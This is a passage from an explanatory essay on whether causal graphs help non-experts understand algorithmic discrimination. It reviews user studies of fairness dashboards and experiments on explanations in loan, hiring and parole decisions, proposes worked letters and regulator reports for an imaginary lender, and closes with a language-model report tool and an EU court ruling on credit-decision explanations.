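In *Outcome-Explorer*, Hoque and Mueller (2021) tested a causal graph on 18 people with no expertise in machine learning. The predictions were about house prices and diabetes, not discrimination. Users could change any feature in the graph and see how the prediction changed. If they fixed a mediator, such as property tax, the arrows leading into it faded, because its causes could no longer affect the price through it. Each person also used SHAP, a popular method that shows how important each feature is but not how the features influence one another.

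The participants had to reach a target, such as a lower house price, with as few changes as possible. They made an average of 5.7 changes to features that could not affect the result when they used SHAP, and 3.0, or 47 percent fewer, when they used the graph. Some people using SHAP kept changing features that it showed to have no importance, partly because they suspected indirect effects. Rehder's participants made a similar mistake when they expected a cause to matter even though its mediator was fixed. The fading arrows seem to have helped people avoid this mistake.

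With the graph, the total number of changes fell from 12.7 to 10.2, which could be due to chance, and people finished no faster. Hoque and Mueller suggest that the graph led people to experiment more with the features that mattered, but the average number of changes to those features rose only from 7.1 to 7.2. People's ratings of their own understanding rose from 4.3 to 6.1 out of 7, although about three in ten of their changes still had no effect.

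*D-BIAS* (Ghai and Mueller, 2022) came closer to path analysis. An algorithm generates an initial graph, regression estimates the strength of each arrow, and the user corrects any arrows that look wrong. D-BIAS then finds every path from the sensitive attribute to the outcome. The user decides which paths are unfair and weakens or deletes arrows on them. The software then generates a new dataset and recalculates the fairness metrics. In a user study, D-BIAS did better than an automated approach on trust, interpretability and accountability, though a user who trusts the tool may still misjudge its paths.

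### What loan officers found intuitive

For *Towards Responsible AI*, Nakao, Strappelli and colleagues (2022) first held workshops with six loan officers and six data scientists at an Italian bank. The participants discussed 1,000 real loan applications and looked at a simple causal graph. One data scientist noticed that gender affected the decision through credit risk, and said the bank would have to ask whether it accepted that influence. A loan officer asked whether they could remove gender if they didn't want it. If the officer meant removing it from the program's inputs, the path through credit risk would have remained.

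After the workshops, the researchers built FairHIL, which arranges the features of a loan application in a circle. A discovery algorithm determines the arrows between them, and thicker arrows mean stronger influences. Sensitive features appear in gold, and each feature contains a small chart of acceptance rates. Clicking on an arrow shows its strength as a number.

Eight other loan officers and nine data scientists tried FairHIL in one-hour sessions, thinking aloud as they used it. All 17 found the causal graph very intuitive, but five of the eight loan officers struggled with the term "target" and four with "sensitive feature". They often took these terms to mean any feature that mattered to the decision. In a graph of discrimination, every path runs from the sensitive feature to the target, so a loan officer who can't identify both can't tell which paths to examine, even if the graph seems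 intuitive.

Nakao and colleagues consider fairness subjective, so they did not measure task success. That is a good reason not to score people's judgments about fairness, but the researchers could still have asked questions with right answers, such as whether the graph contained a path from citizenship to approval.

Participants' comments don't fill this gap. One participant pointed out that age could affect the result indirectly, but this participant was a data scientist with a doctorate. A loan officer said the graph made it clearer that age mattered more than gender or citizenship, and called this "like a confirmation" of past experience. The officer may have been right, but people tend to see more causation in data when they already expect it, so agreement with experience is weak evidence that the officer read the graph correctly.

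Everyone liked being able to simplify the graph, and some did so by hiding features with only weak links to others. This can hide discrimination, because many weak proxies can together reveal a person's sex or race.

### FairAware's recruiters and job seekers

Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested understanding much more fully in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*. They recruited 35 human-resources employees and 35 job seekers online to use FairAware, a dashboard for checking a program that suggests vacancies to job seekers. The dashboard's home page gives each group a fairness score based on four metrics.

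The causal graph is on a separate page. It has seven features, including age, gender, work experience and employment gaps, and a *fit score*, the program's measure of how well a candidate's skills match a vacancy. Thicker arrows stand for stronger relationships. Users could object to an arrow, but this changed nothing elsewhere in the dashboard.

Participants spent about 17 minutes on three tasks. First they chose an attribute, such as gender, and named the group that suffered the most bias. Then they decided how much weight to give each metric. Finally, they looked for other attributes that might have influenced the bias they had found.

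In the first task, 42 of the 70 participants named the most disadvantaged group correctly. Fourteen gave unclear answers, typically "gender" instead of a group such as women, and 14 were wrong. Younger people and those who spent longer on the tasks did better, but a higher score on a test of understanding did not predict success. Verheyden and colleagues explain that the dashboard shows at a glance which groups score worst. Nobody needed the causal graph for this task, so we can learn little from the 42 correct answers about how well participants understood it.

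The researchers built the causal page for the third task, but only ten people used it for that task, five from each group. Sixteen called it the least helpful part of the dashboard. Seven called it the most helpful, but only two of those seven had used it for the third task, and two others misread the graph when tested. Five people who said the graph was hard to interpret read it correctly.

These numbers are small, and people who praised the page may have used it for something else. But a survey of opinions alone would have counted two people who misread the graph as successes and five who read it correctly as failures.

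Participants saw a causal graph and had to pick from a list the attributes that would change if attribute "A" changed for a person. They earned a mark only if they picked exactly the right ones. They then had to name the attribute that would change the most, for half a mark. A person can answer both questions by following arrows and comparing their thickness. Neither question covers the difference between a direct and an indirect effect, or how much of a gap runs along a path. Verheyden and colleagues don't report how many of the 70 participants answered these questions correctly.

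### Felt and measured understanding

The two graph questions were part of a nine-question test that was mostly about the metrics and the overall fairness score. The median result was 40 percent before the tasks and 43 percent afterwards. To report their felt understanding, participants rated their agreement with four statements, such as "It is easy to follow what the system does."

The rank correlation between how well people felt they understood and how well they scored was only 0.26, so rank on one measure accounts for roughly 7 percent of the variation in rank on the other. The human-resources employees were no better than the job seekers at judging their own understanding.

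Felt understanding was more closely related to how comfortable people already were with fairness metrics (a correlation of 0.51) and graphs (0.44). It was lower among people who found the tasks demanding. Verheyden and colleagues conclude that familiarity improves felt understanding but not measured understanding. That is slightly too strong for graphs, because comfort with graphs also correlated with the test score (0.26). Still, a loan officer may say that a causal graph is clear more because they are used to graphs than because they have read this one correctly. The praise for FairHIL's graph is hard to interpret for the same reason.

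Measured understanding also depends on the type of question. FairAware's *impact ratio* is the rate at which one group receives suggestions divided by the rate for the most favoured group. Before the tasks, 40 people chose the correct definition from a list. Sixteen of them then scored zero when asked to explain the term in their own words, even though the list was still on the screen. Multiple-choice questions about causal graphs may overstate people's understanding in the same way.

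### What correlations can teach about causes

FairAware calls its graph causal, but the thickness of an arrow shows the strength of a correlation. If the imaginary lender's graph worked the same way and the two groups were equally large, the correlation between group and approval under the original rule would be 0.19. It would reflect the whole 19-point gap, not just the 5 points from the direct path.

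If the lender then stopped reading the group field and changed nothing else, the remaining 14 points would still give a correlation of 0.14. An arrow from group to approval would be almost three-quarters as thick as before, and readers would see direct discrimination that no longer existed.

The data behind FairAware present a similar problem. Verheyden and colleagues generated records of 10,000 imaginary candidates and planted biases that human-resources employees had described in interviews. They gave women two fewer skills on average and a higher chance of an employment gap. The fit score is the share of a vacancy's required skills that a candidate has. Because there are 18 possible skills, losing two at random lowers the expected score by 2/18, or about 11 percentage points. The planted influences of gender are therefore:

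- gender → skills → fit score
- gender → employment gap

Skills are missing from FairAware's graph, so an arrow from gender to the fit score would look like a direct effect. Gender also confounds the relationship between employment gaps and the score. Women have more gaps and lower scores, so gaps and low scores are correlated, although nothing in the description of the data suggests that a gap lowers anyone's score. A user who relied on correlations to explain women's low scores could reasonably, but wrongly, blame employment gaps.

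The test questions have the same weakness. They ask what would happen if someone changed an attribute, but a correlation only describes how attributes vary together in observed data. Some arrows may match real influences in the simulation, but the thickest arrow need not show the largest influence, and a participant who knew this could have lost marks for answering accordingly.

A display of correlations can still show people that gender is related to many of a program's other inputs, which is a reason to doubt that deleting gender would be enough. It can also help them decide which features to investigate. But a recruiter can't learn from it whether ignoring employment gaps would help women.

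Because the data were synthetic, Verheyden and colleagues knew the right answers and could have checked whether the influences people named in the third task were real. They report which page people used, but not whether the answers were correct. Their participants also judged invented candidates, with nothing at stake. A recruiter examining an employer's own program might take more care over the graph or have a reason to prefer one explanation.

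### Strong arrows and strong paths

As their designers describe them, none of the five tools showed users a computed effect for a path through a mediator. This is how close each one came:

| Tool | What the graph showed | What users could learn about a path |
|---|---|---|
| Silva | Arrows learned from data | Which features lie on it |
| Outcome-Explorer | Arrows with estimated strengths | How the prediction responds when they change a feature |
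| D-BIAS | Arrows with estimated strengths | How fairness metrics respond when they weaken or delete an arrow |
| FairHIL | Arrows with estimated strengths | The strength of each arrow on it |
| FairAware | Arrows with correlation strengths | Which correlations along it are strongest |

Yan and colleagues say they left out path effects because computing them automatically requires strong assumptions that rarely hold in practice. The objection is fair, but a graph learned from data also depends on strong assumptions, and a user may not notice them if the screen shows only arrows.

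The strengths of individual arrows are a poor guide to the effects of paths. Here are the figures for the lender's original rule, in percentage points:

| Path | Strength of each arrow | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|
| group → approval | 5 | 5 |
| group → district → approval | 40, then 15 | 6 |
| group → income → approval | 20, then 40 | 8 |

If line thickness showed these strengths, the direct arrow would be only an eighth as thick as the thickest arrows, and many readers would probably dismiss it. Yet the direct path contributes almost as much to the gap as the path through district. To see this, a reader has to multiply the strengths along the district path, which is hard to do by eye. None of these studies tested whether people can do it.

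D-BIAS lets users avoid the multiplication by deleting an arrow and seeing how much the gap shrinks. For the lender's original rule, deleting district → approval should reduce the gap by 6 points, which is the correct effect. Under the revised rule, where district counts only against people with low incomes, deleting the arrow would overstate the path's effect. Deleting an arrow that several paths share would show only their combined effect.

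Some tools compute something close to the effect of the direct path, but under another name. *I think this is fair* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2026) examines how 26 people without AI expertise judged a credit-rating program. The participants could consult causal graphs as background and choose from eight fairness metrics. One metric, which the researchers call counterfactual fairness, measures whether the decision changes when a feature such as gender is changed and all the others stay the same. Because the mediators stay fixed, this tests only the direct path from the feature to the decision.

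It was also the most popular metric. Participants chose it for 31 of their 128 combinations of features and metrics, often because they wanted to remove the influence of features they thought irrelevant. But a program could pass this test and still discriminate through district. FairAware has a similar metric, the share of recommendations that would change if a candidate's gender or another sensitive attribute were different. Both tools present these results separately from the causal graph, so users don't see which path the number describes.

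Luo and colleagues concluded that participants had understood the features and metrics, based on what they said as they worked. Such comments are better evidence than a rating of how easy the tool felt, but explaining a choice of metric is a different skill from reading a path in the graph. One participant found the interactions between features "super clear", while another said the many related parameters were hard to take in.

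These studies therefore leave open whether non-experts can understand a statement such as "district accounts for 6 of the 19 points". Readers might think that the lender rejected 6 percent of applicants because of their district, or that district accounts for 6 percent of the gap, when it accounts for almost a third. They might also not realise that the figure would change if the analyst drew the graph differently. A direct test could give people the lender's three path effects and ask how large the gap would be if the lender entered the same group for everyone and changed nothing else. People who only compared the thickness of the arrows could not work out the answer.

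## Whether seeing the route changes judgments and decisions

A loan officer may correctly read that district accounts for 6 of the imaginary lender's 19 points and still think the district penalty is fair, or think it unfair and go on rejecting the same people. Noticing that a program disadvantages a group, judging this unfair and deciding differently are separate outcomes, and an explanation can change one without changing the others. None of the experiments below showed anyone a causal graph, but one tested what happens when people learn about the arrow that an ordinary explanation leaves out.

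### Bias through gender and bias through university

Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 350 people in the US to judge whether loan applicants would repay on time. Participants saw each applicant's profile and an AI system's prediction. The profiles came from real loans on the lending site Prosper and gave the size and purpose of the loan and the applicant's occupation, employment status and state. The researchers added one invented feature. Some participants saw the applicant's gender, and others saw their university, which might be a women's college.

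The researchers assigned genders so that about 60 percent of the men and 40 percent of the women had repaid on time, and they assigned universities to fit the genders. Models trained on these records learned to mark down either women or graduates of women's colleges. The bias therefore ran along one of two paths:

- gender → prediction
- gender → university → prediction

University is a proxy in the second path, as district is for the imaginary lender.

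Each participant judged ten applicants, five of each sex. The AI predicted that two of the women and three of the men would repay, so on its own it accepted women at 0.67 times the rate of men. A bar chart also showed 206 of the participants how far each feature had pushed the prediction towards repayment or lateness.

After this round, the researchers told everyone that the AI had accepted women at about 65 percent of the men's rate, which fails the four-fifths rule. About half of the people in the university group also saw a chart of how strongly each college was associated with women or men. The other half instead read a general warning that programs can discriminate through features such as zip code. Everyone then judged ten more applicants.

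After each round, participants rated from 1 to 5 whether the AI was fair across genders, and said whether unfairness was a reason they had disagreed with it. The rating mixes noticing bias with judging it to be unfair, because someone who saw the bias and thought it justified could still call the AI fair. One participant who knew about the bias wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to."

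### Noticing more and deciding worse

The table shows the main changes. Those in brackets could be due to chance.

| Bias through | What people saw | Compared with | Fairness rating | Named unfairness as a reason | Women's acceptance rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Explanations | Neither | −0.89 | +33 points | −0.13 |
| University | Explanations | Neither | (+0.11) | (−3 points) | −0.10 |
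| University | Bias and college chart | Neither | −0.42 | +16 points | (+0.06) |
| University | Explanations, bias and college chart | Explanations only | −0.66 | +22 points | +0.16 |
| University | Explanations, bias and college chart | Neither | −0.46 | +15 points | (+0.03) |

Explanations helped people notice gender bias when gender affected the decision directly, but not when it affected the decision through the applicant's university. People can easily recognise that a bar showing that being female counts against an applicant is unfair, but a similar bar beside a college's name looks to them like an opinion about the college.

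In both groups, however, explanations led people to treat women and men less equally. The acceptance rate for women fell by 13 percentage points when the profile gave gender and by 7 points when it gave university, while the rate for men hardly changed. Explanations of the gender bias helped people notice it but made them worse at correcting it. The people who saw these explanations still treated women and men more equally than the AI did on its own.

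Participants' comments suggest how this happened. Without explanations, some people thought poorly of mixed colleges, although the AI counted them in an applicant's favour. With explanations, people began to favour mixed colleges, as the AI did, and one wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college." Goyal and colleagues suggest that explanations help people rationalise a prediction instead of challenging it. They cite an earlier experiment on rental housing by Wang, Liang and Yin, in which explanations made decisions less fair even after participants stopped seeing the AI's predictions.

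Explanations also raised accuracy, by 4 points in the gender group and 2 in the university group. This is weak evidence in their favour, because the researchers built the data so that women repaid less often, and a participant who favoured men would tend to score as more accurate.

When people overrule an AI they suspect of bias, they may overrule the wrong predictions. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked people to predict occupations from short biographies with an AI's help. According to Gallaga's summary of the study, *When Should Humans Override AI?*, people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI when its explanations highlighted gender than when they highlighted words relevant to the job. These overrides were no more accurate than the others.

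### Supplying the missing arrow

An ordinary feature explanation describes what a program does with its inputs, so it covers the link from university to prediction but not the link from gender to university, which is a fact about society. A causal graph includes both links. Similarly, a rejected applicant who learns only that her district counted against her also needs to know that her group is more likely to live in low-score districts.

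The college chart supplied the missing arrow and helped people notice the bias, whether or not they had explanations. Their decisions became clearly more equal only when they had both the chart and explanations. In that case, the ratio of women's to men's acceptance rates rose by 0.16.

That gain started from the low point that the explanations had created. People who saw everything ended up only 0.03 above people who saw neither explanations nor disclosures, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who saw the college chart without explanations did about as well. Goyal and colleagues therefore recommend the combination for helping people notice bias through a proxy, but not for making their decisions fairer.

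Comparing the chart with the general warning about proxies helps to separate the effect of seeing the link from the effect of learning that the AI was biased. Among people with explanations, those who got only the warning improved their ratio by 0.10, and those who saw the college chart improved theirs by 0.16. Each figure has a margin of error of about 0.07, so seeing the link may not have made decisions any fairer than the warning alone did. It probably did help people recognise the problem, since the share who named unfairness as a reason for disagreeing rose by 22 points with the chart and by only 3 with the warning.

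The disclosures may not have caused all of these changes. The survey between the rounds asked about fairness across genders, which could have prompted people to think about it, and nobody judged a second set of applicants without seeing a disclosure.

Knowing the route also isn't enough for people to decide what to do about a particular applicant. After seeing the college chart, many participants acknowledged the bias but still agreed with the AI that a woman would repay late, or gave a neutral answer, which the researchers counted as agreement. Some had trouble remembering which colleges were for women. To correct a prediction, participants also had to estimate what it would have been without the penalty for the college. A path-specific effect for the individual applicant could help them make that estimate, but Goyal and colleagues didn't provide one.

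The college chart showed correlations, which were a reasonable substitute for a causal arrow here because the researchers had generated each applicant's university from gender, and no other feature that participants saw was strongly related to gender. In real data, a confounder could produce the same correlation, and the chart could mislead people in the same way as FairAware's arrows. The experiment supports telling people about the link between a group and a proxy, but it can't show whether a causal graph would do this better than a chart or a sentence.

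### Explaining where the bias came from

A fuller explanation could also describe how a program came to be biased. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025), in *Lay Perceptions of Algorithmic Discrimination in the Context of Systemic Injustice*, tested this kind of explanation with 716 people in the US. Everyone read about a company whose algorithm gave Black job applicants lower scores than white applicants with similar qualifications. Participants didn't have to notice the bias themselves, so the experiment mainly measured how they judged it.

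Half of the participants first read two paragraphs about racial discrimination in hiring. The researchers also divided the participants into three groups. One group got no explanation of the algorithm, another read that it learns from the company's past decisions, and the third also read that it will repeat any bias in those decisions.

The explanations increased agreement that algorithms perpetuate human bias. On a scale from −3 to 3, average agreement was 1.25 without an explanation. It was 0.60 points higher than that among people who read that the algorithm learns from past decisions, and 0.76 points higher among those who also read that it repeats the bias in those decisions. But the explanations had no detectable overall effect on how fair people thought the algorithm was or how much they trusted it. Among people who had not read about the history, these ratings changed by about 0.2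 points at most.

One reason may be that the ratings had little room to fall. Everyone knew that the algorithm discriminated, and the averages for fairness and trust were already between −1.3 and −1.4. An explanation might matter more in a case like the lender's, where people can reasonably disagree about whether a path is acceptable.

The explanations did affect whom people blamed. Among those who had not read about the history, learning that the algorithm copies past decisions lowered blame for its developers by 0.70 points on a seven-point scale and raised blame for the company using it by 0.48. Explaining where a disparity comes from may therefore change who people think should fix it, even if it doesn't change how unfair they think the disparity is.

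After reading the history of discrimination, white participants rated the algorithm's scores about 0.27 points less fair, while other participants rated them 0.39 points fairer. Lima and colleagues suggest that a reminder of human prejudice may have made the algorithm look better by comparison, though they did not establish the reason. White participants also trusted the algorithm about 0.6 points less when they read that it would repeat past bias, while other participants' trust hardly changed. Explaining the arrow from group to district by describing what landlords did could likewise increase disagreement between a lender's staff and its applicants.

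Lima and colleagues did not ask participants to make hiring decisions. The closest measure was whether participants thought the company should stop using the algorithm. They report no significant effect of the explanations on this measure, although one comparison in their appendix shows a rise of 0.49 points among people who read that the algorithm repeats bias but had not read about the history. This is weak evidence because it is one result among many comparisons.

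Explanations of particular predictions may influence judgments more than general accounts of how algorithms learn. In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) showed more than 160 people four kinds of explanation for predictions of reoffending based on the COMPAS data. One kind stated whether changing the defendant's race would change the prediction, which tests only the direct path. The style of explanation affected how fair participants thought the model was, and different styles exposed different problems. Participants' existing views about using race as a feature also affected their judgments. Participants weren't asked to decide any cases.

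### Explanations of bias in parole decisions

The strongest claim that explanations lead to fairer decisions comes from a study of parole decisions. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, recruited 48 people in the US, with equal numbers of Black and white men and women. Participants granted or denied parole to people whose criminal histories came from the COMPAS data. The researchers paired each history with every combination of race and sex, so neither race nor sex could help predict who would reoffend.

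Every participant worked under three conditions, in varying order: alone, with an AI's recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a chart of the AI's racial bias. The chart showed the size and direction of the bias, with a bar for each feature's contribution. This is closer to a path-by-path breakdown than anything Goyal and colleagues showed. The paper proposes calculating each contribution by shuffling one feature's values at random among the candidates and measuring how much the bias changes. The result isn't a path-specific effect, because shuffling a feature also breaks its legitimate connection with reoffending.

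The researchers used random numbers to generate the charts for the experiment. The AI's recommendations were also artificial and were right exactly half the time.

For each participant, Daish and colleagues calculated the difference in accuracy between Black and white candidates, and between men and women, ignoring which group came out ahead. The average differences fell sharply when people had the charts, and the researchers concluded that the charts had reduced bias. But participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with charts, and differences of this kind shrink by themselves as the number of decisions grows. The last column gives the average difference to expect from people who are right 60 percent of the time for every group and so have no bias at all:

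| Condition | Decisions | Difference by race | Difference by sex | Expected from chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 27 points | 24 points | about 27 points |
| With recommendations | 16 | 17 points | 17 points | about 19 points |
| With recommendations and charts | 32 | 11 points | 11 points | about 14 points |

Chance alone can explain the whole decline. Daish and colleagues say a simulation they ran before the study showed no significant effect from the different numbers of decisions, but this is hard to reconcile with the arithmetic.

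Their other results give little sign that the charts changed what people did. Participants followed the AI's recommendation 59 percent of the time without the charts and 57 percent with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Accuracy stayed at about 60 percent throughout. The share of parole denials that were correct rose from 45 percent when people worked alone to 63 percent with the charts, but this share is also unreliable when someone makes only eight decisions and may deny parole just once or twice.

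The charts also made the recommendations harder to use, with an average usability score of 65 out of 100, compared with 73 for recommendations alone. After watching a video about how to read the charts, participants correctly identified the amount of bias 65 percent of the time and its direction, meaning which group the AI disadvantaged, 60 percent of the time. Daish and colleagues call this a high degree of understanding, but someone who gets the direction wrong and tries to compensate would make the bias worse.

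## Preparing an explanation for a non-expert

Training alone doesn't make an explanation clear. In the parole experiment, people often misread the charts even after watching a video about them. That experiment and the ones on diets and dashboards didn't test written accounts of path effects with rejected applicants or regulators, so the procedure below is a proposal based on what confused people in other tasks.

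The example uses the imaginary lender with its original rule. For an unsecured loan, the regulator lets the lender use income but not group or district.

### Seven steps

1. Fix the reader's question. "Did my group count against me?" could mean that the program penalised the group on her form, or that it penalised something more common in her group. It could also mean that she would have got the loan if she had been born into the other group. That last question requires a guess about where she would have lived and what she would have earned. A regulator's question is about thousands of applicants, such as how much of the gap comes through forbidden paths.

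2. Show only the paths that bear on the question. In experiments on everyday decisions, small diagrams helped people and crowded ones didn't. But a lender could crop out the path that embarrasses it, so the text has to mention what the picture omits.

3. Label each arrow as known from the program or assumed about society. Running the program again can test the arrow from district to approval, but not the one from group to district. Solid and dashed arrows can mark the difference. The key must explain them, because statisticians often use a dashed line for a hidden common cause.

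4. Give sizes in people per hundred, and say which people. "Six points" leaves readers guessing what the number is a percentage of. Counts can mislead too. In a set of German credit records, Kareem and Çeliktaş estimated that about 20 in 100 decisions would change if sex changed along the direct path only, yet the rates of favourable predictions for men and women differed by less than 9 in 100. The larger number includes every changed decision, whereas gains and losses can cancel out in a difference between rates.

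5. State who judged a path objectionable, and when. Otherwise the verdict looks like a result of the calculation. Two experts who independently labelled the graph for Kareem and Çeliktaş's simulated applicants did not fully agree. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.81 on which arrows existed and 0.74 on which were acceptable. Kareem and Çeliktaş also want lenders to publish the labelled graph before using a program, and to put a digital fingerprint of it in the signed record of each decision. This would stop a lender from quietly changing the graph after a complaint, though it can't show that the graph is right.

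6. Show a rival graph if it changes the answer. Readers who see only one graph have no reason to suspect that another would give a different explanation, as happened with the census data on income. If the rival leaves the answer unchanged, it only adds clutter.

7. Test understanding before sending the explanation. People's own sense of whether they understand is a poor guide. Verheyden and colleagues recommend short built-in questions, such as whether a fairness score would rise, fall or stay the same if one group's results got worse. Even a small trial helps. Five people tried their dashboard before the main study and exposed five design problems, including an example that led to a misreading of one metric.

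### The applicant's letter

Suppose a rejected applicant from the protected group has a low income and lives in a low-score district. Her graph has three boxes, labelled "your group", "your district" and "our decision". Solid arrows run from group and from district to the decision, and a dashed arrow runs from group to district. The letter reads:

> You asked whether we held your group or the place where you live against you. We held both against you. Our program used three facts about you: your group, your district's score and your income. Of every 100 applicants with the same three facts, it approves 10. It would approve 15 if their forms showed the other group, 25 if they lived in a high-score district, or 50 if they had a high income. Chance decides which of them it approves, so we can't say for certain what it would have decided for you if one of these facts had been different. The solid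 arrows in the picture show what our program does. We checked them by changing each entry and running the program again. The dashed arrow shows our belief that landlords in this city turn people from your group away from some districts, which we can't check that way. Of every 100 applicants from your group, 60 live in low-score districts, compared with 20 of every 100 other applicants. We left income out of the picture because you didn't ask about it, but it made the biggest difference to your chances. On 3 March, the credit regulator decided that we may consider income for this kind of loan, but not group or district. Without the penalties for group and district, we would approve 30 of every 100 applicants with your income. You can ask a member of staff to reconsider your application, and you can complain to the regulator.

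Few lenders would include the letter's opening lines unless a regulator required it. But if the letter said only that the lender had "considered several factors", the applicant would have nothing to challenge.

The letter omits the lender's 36 percent approval rate for her group because that average includes people with high incomes and people in better districts, while her own chance was 10 percent. It also doesn't say that she would have got the loan if her form had shown the other group, because the chance of that is only about 6 percent.

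She doesn't need a second graph. If landlords turn out not to be the reason her group lives where it does, the lender will have to correct that sentence, but the figures of 10, 15, 25 and 50 will stay the same.

### The regulator's version

A regulator needs more detail about the evidence. Zanna and colleagues propose a document called a *Causal Card*, which records the claim, the graph, the main assumptions and omissions, whether other plausible graphs give the same answer, how secure this makes the claim, and what the institution will do about it. Each claim is rated separately, which suits the lender because the figure for the direct path is much more secure than the one for district. Zanna and colleagues have not tested the cards on readers.

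The regulator's graph has four boxes: group, district, income and approval. Solid arrows run from group, district and income to approval. Dashed arrows run from group to district and from group to income, and no arrow connects district with income. The text reads:

> The lender approves 55 of every 100 applicants from the comparison group and 36 of every 100 from the protected group. Of the 19-approval difference, 11 are due to paths that the regulator ruled unacceptable on 3 March, before anyone had calculated the size of their effects.

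| Path | Missing approvals per 100 applicants | Ruling | Evidence | How secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| group → approval | 5 | Unacceptable | Tests of the program | Stable |
| group → district → approval | 6 | Unacceptable | Tests of the program, and an assumption about housing | Sensitive to assumptions |
| group → income → approval | 8 | Acceptable | Tests of the program, and an assumption about jobs | Sensitive to assumptions |
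| Total | 19 | | | |

> The same records also fit a rival graph in which group doesn't influence district. In this graph, newcomers to the city live in low-score districts whatever their group, and a larger share of the protected group are newcomers. The 6 approvals lost through district would then be a spurious part of the gap, and group would cause 13 of the 19 missing approvals instead of all of them. If the lender recorded when applicants arrived in the city, which it doesn't, an analyst could check whether members of different groups who arrived at the same time still live in different districts. Under either graph, abolishing the district penalty would reduce the gap from 19 to 13. The records leave out anyone whom staff discouraged from applying. The regulator will order the lender to remove both penalties and to report its new approval rates after six months.

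The rival graph belongs here because it changes how much of the gap is due to group membership. It doesn't justify the district penalty, since a neutral rule can be indirect discrimination regardless of why people live where they do.

Wording matters most when an analysis finds nothing. Zanna and colleagues contrast "no race-related causal pathway was identified under this specification" with the much stronger claim that race has no causal influence.

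### A version to avoid

Suppose the two groups are racial and equally large, and the lender adds its 10-point bonus for applicants over 40. The gap widens to 21 points, of which 2 are spurious because the protected group is younger. A careless explanation might read:

> Race caused the 21-point gap in approvals. In our graph, the arrow from race to the decision is as thick as the arrow from district, so the program gives them equal weight. Race itself explains 24 percent of the gap, district 29 percent and income 38 percent. You lost 6 points because of where you live.

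Two of the 21 points come from the difference in age, not from race. The arrows for race and district are equally thick because thickness shows correlation, which is 0.21 for both, but the program subtracts 5 points for race and 15 for a low-score district.

The percentages add up to only 91 because the writer left out the spurious part. Counts would have made the omission easier to spot, since 5, 6 and 8 add up to 19, not 21.

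The last sentence presents a difference between groups as something that happened to one person. The protected group loses an average of 9 points to the district penalty and the comparison group loses 3, a difference of 6. No individual applicant loses 6 points, because the penalty is 15 points for applicants in low-score districts and zero for everyone else.

### Three comprehension questions

These questions go with the regulator's version. Each should also offer "I don't know" as an answer, so that readers don't have to guess.

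| Question | Right answer | What a wrong answer reveals |
|---|---|---|
| If the lender entered the comparison group on every form and changed nothing else, how large would the gap be, per 100 applicants? | 14 | "0" means the reader thinks that hiding the group removes its influence through district and income. "5" means the reader has confused the part that disappears with the part that remains. |
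| An applicant from the protected group lives in a high-score district. By how much did the district penalty lower her chance? | Not at all | "6 in 100" means the reader has applied a difference between groups to one person. |
| New research shows that group has no influence on where people live. Does this change the program's penalty for low-score districts, the explanation of the gap, both or neither? | Only the explanation | "The penalty" or "both" means the reader has mistaken an assumption about society for a fact about the program. "Neither" means the reader thinks the 6 points are a causal effect whatever the graph. |

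The questions about the high-score district and the new research would also work for the applicant's letter. The other question would become "How many of every 100 applicants like you would we approve if their forms showed the other group?" The answer is 15.

It also helps to ask a few people to explain an answer in their own words, which is a harder test than choosing from a list. If several people make the same mistake, the writer should change the text.

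Verheyden and colleagues also suggest that organisers should give more weight to people who pass a short test when groups discuss fairness. This would be a bad rule for complaints, because an applicant who gets all three questions wrong may still have a good objection to the lender's use of her district.

### Letting a language model write the report

FairMind, the software from Berarducci and colleagues, writes the explanation automatically. The user supplies the data and chooses the sensitive attribute, target, confounders and mediators. The software computes the effects with fixed formulas and sends only the results, not individual records, to a small OpenAI language model, which turns them into a report. The model's instructions forbid inventing numbers.

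Berarducci and colleagues compared giving a language model the computed effects with giving it the raw data. They used records of 395 students, with gender as the sensitive attribute, passing an exam as the target and study time as the mediator. From the raw data, the model got the total effect wrong and drew a false conclusion about study time. It also processed 15,150 tokens (the small units of text that language models work with), compared with 5,673 for the computed effects.

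This is a good reason to keep the calculation separate from the writing, but it is only one example with one small model. A stronger model that can write and run its own code might well get the arithmetic right.

Accurate arithmetic doesn't help if the graph is wrong. The instructions restrict the model to the results it receives, but don't require it to list the assumptions behind the graph, say who chose the confounders or mention an alternative graph. If the user makes relationship status a confounder of sex and income, as Berarducci and colleagues did, a model that follows the instructions will report that the gap is mainly spurious, and a fluent report could make that mistake more convincing.

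The instructions also require the model to interpret each effect in terms of "fairness and potential discrimination", but they don't specify which paths anyone has judged acceptable. They also require "data-scientist friendly" language, an odd choice for reports meant to suit non-specialists.

The results themselves can confuse readers. In the analysis with relationship status, the direct effect was −0.5 points, the indirect effect −1.0 and the spurious part 16.8. These add up to 15.3, but the gap was 17.4. FairMind uses Pearl's formula, which reverses the indirect effect, so the reader has to subtract that effect. The instructions require the model to mention the different starting point, but few non-experts would know how to use that information. Reporting the indirect effect as +1.0 would solve the problem.

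Berarducci and colleagues say that non-specialists can easily interpret the reports, but describe no test with readers. In a user study, some people could read a FairMind report while others read the same effects in the regulator's format, and both groups could then answer the three questions. Some reports should be based on a misclassified confounder, to test whether readers notice.

### What EU law requires

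The main EU ruling on explanations of automated credit decisions concerned a customer who was refused a phone contract costing €10 a month. The blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) reports that an Austrian mobile operator turned her down because she had failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, although her credit score was good. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people in her position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet hadn't provided it, and a second court asked the EU's Court of Justice what the company had to do.

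The Court answered on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (CJEU, 2025), a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Giving her the algorithm is not enough. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much she may see.

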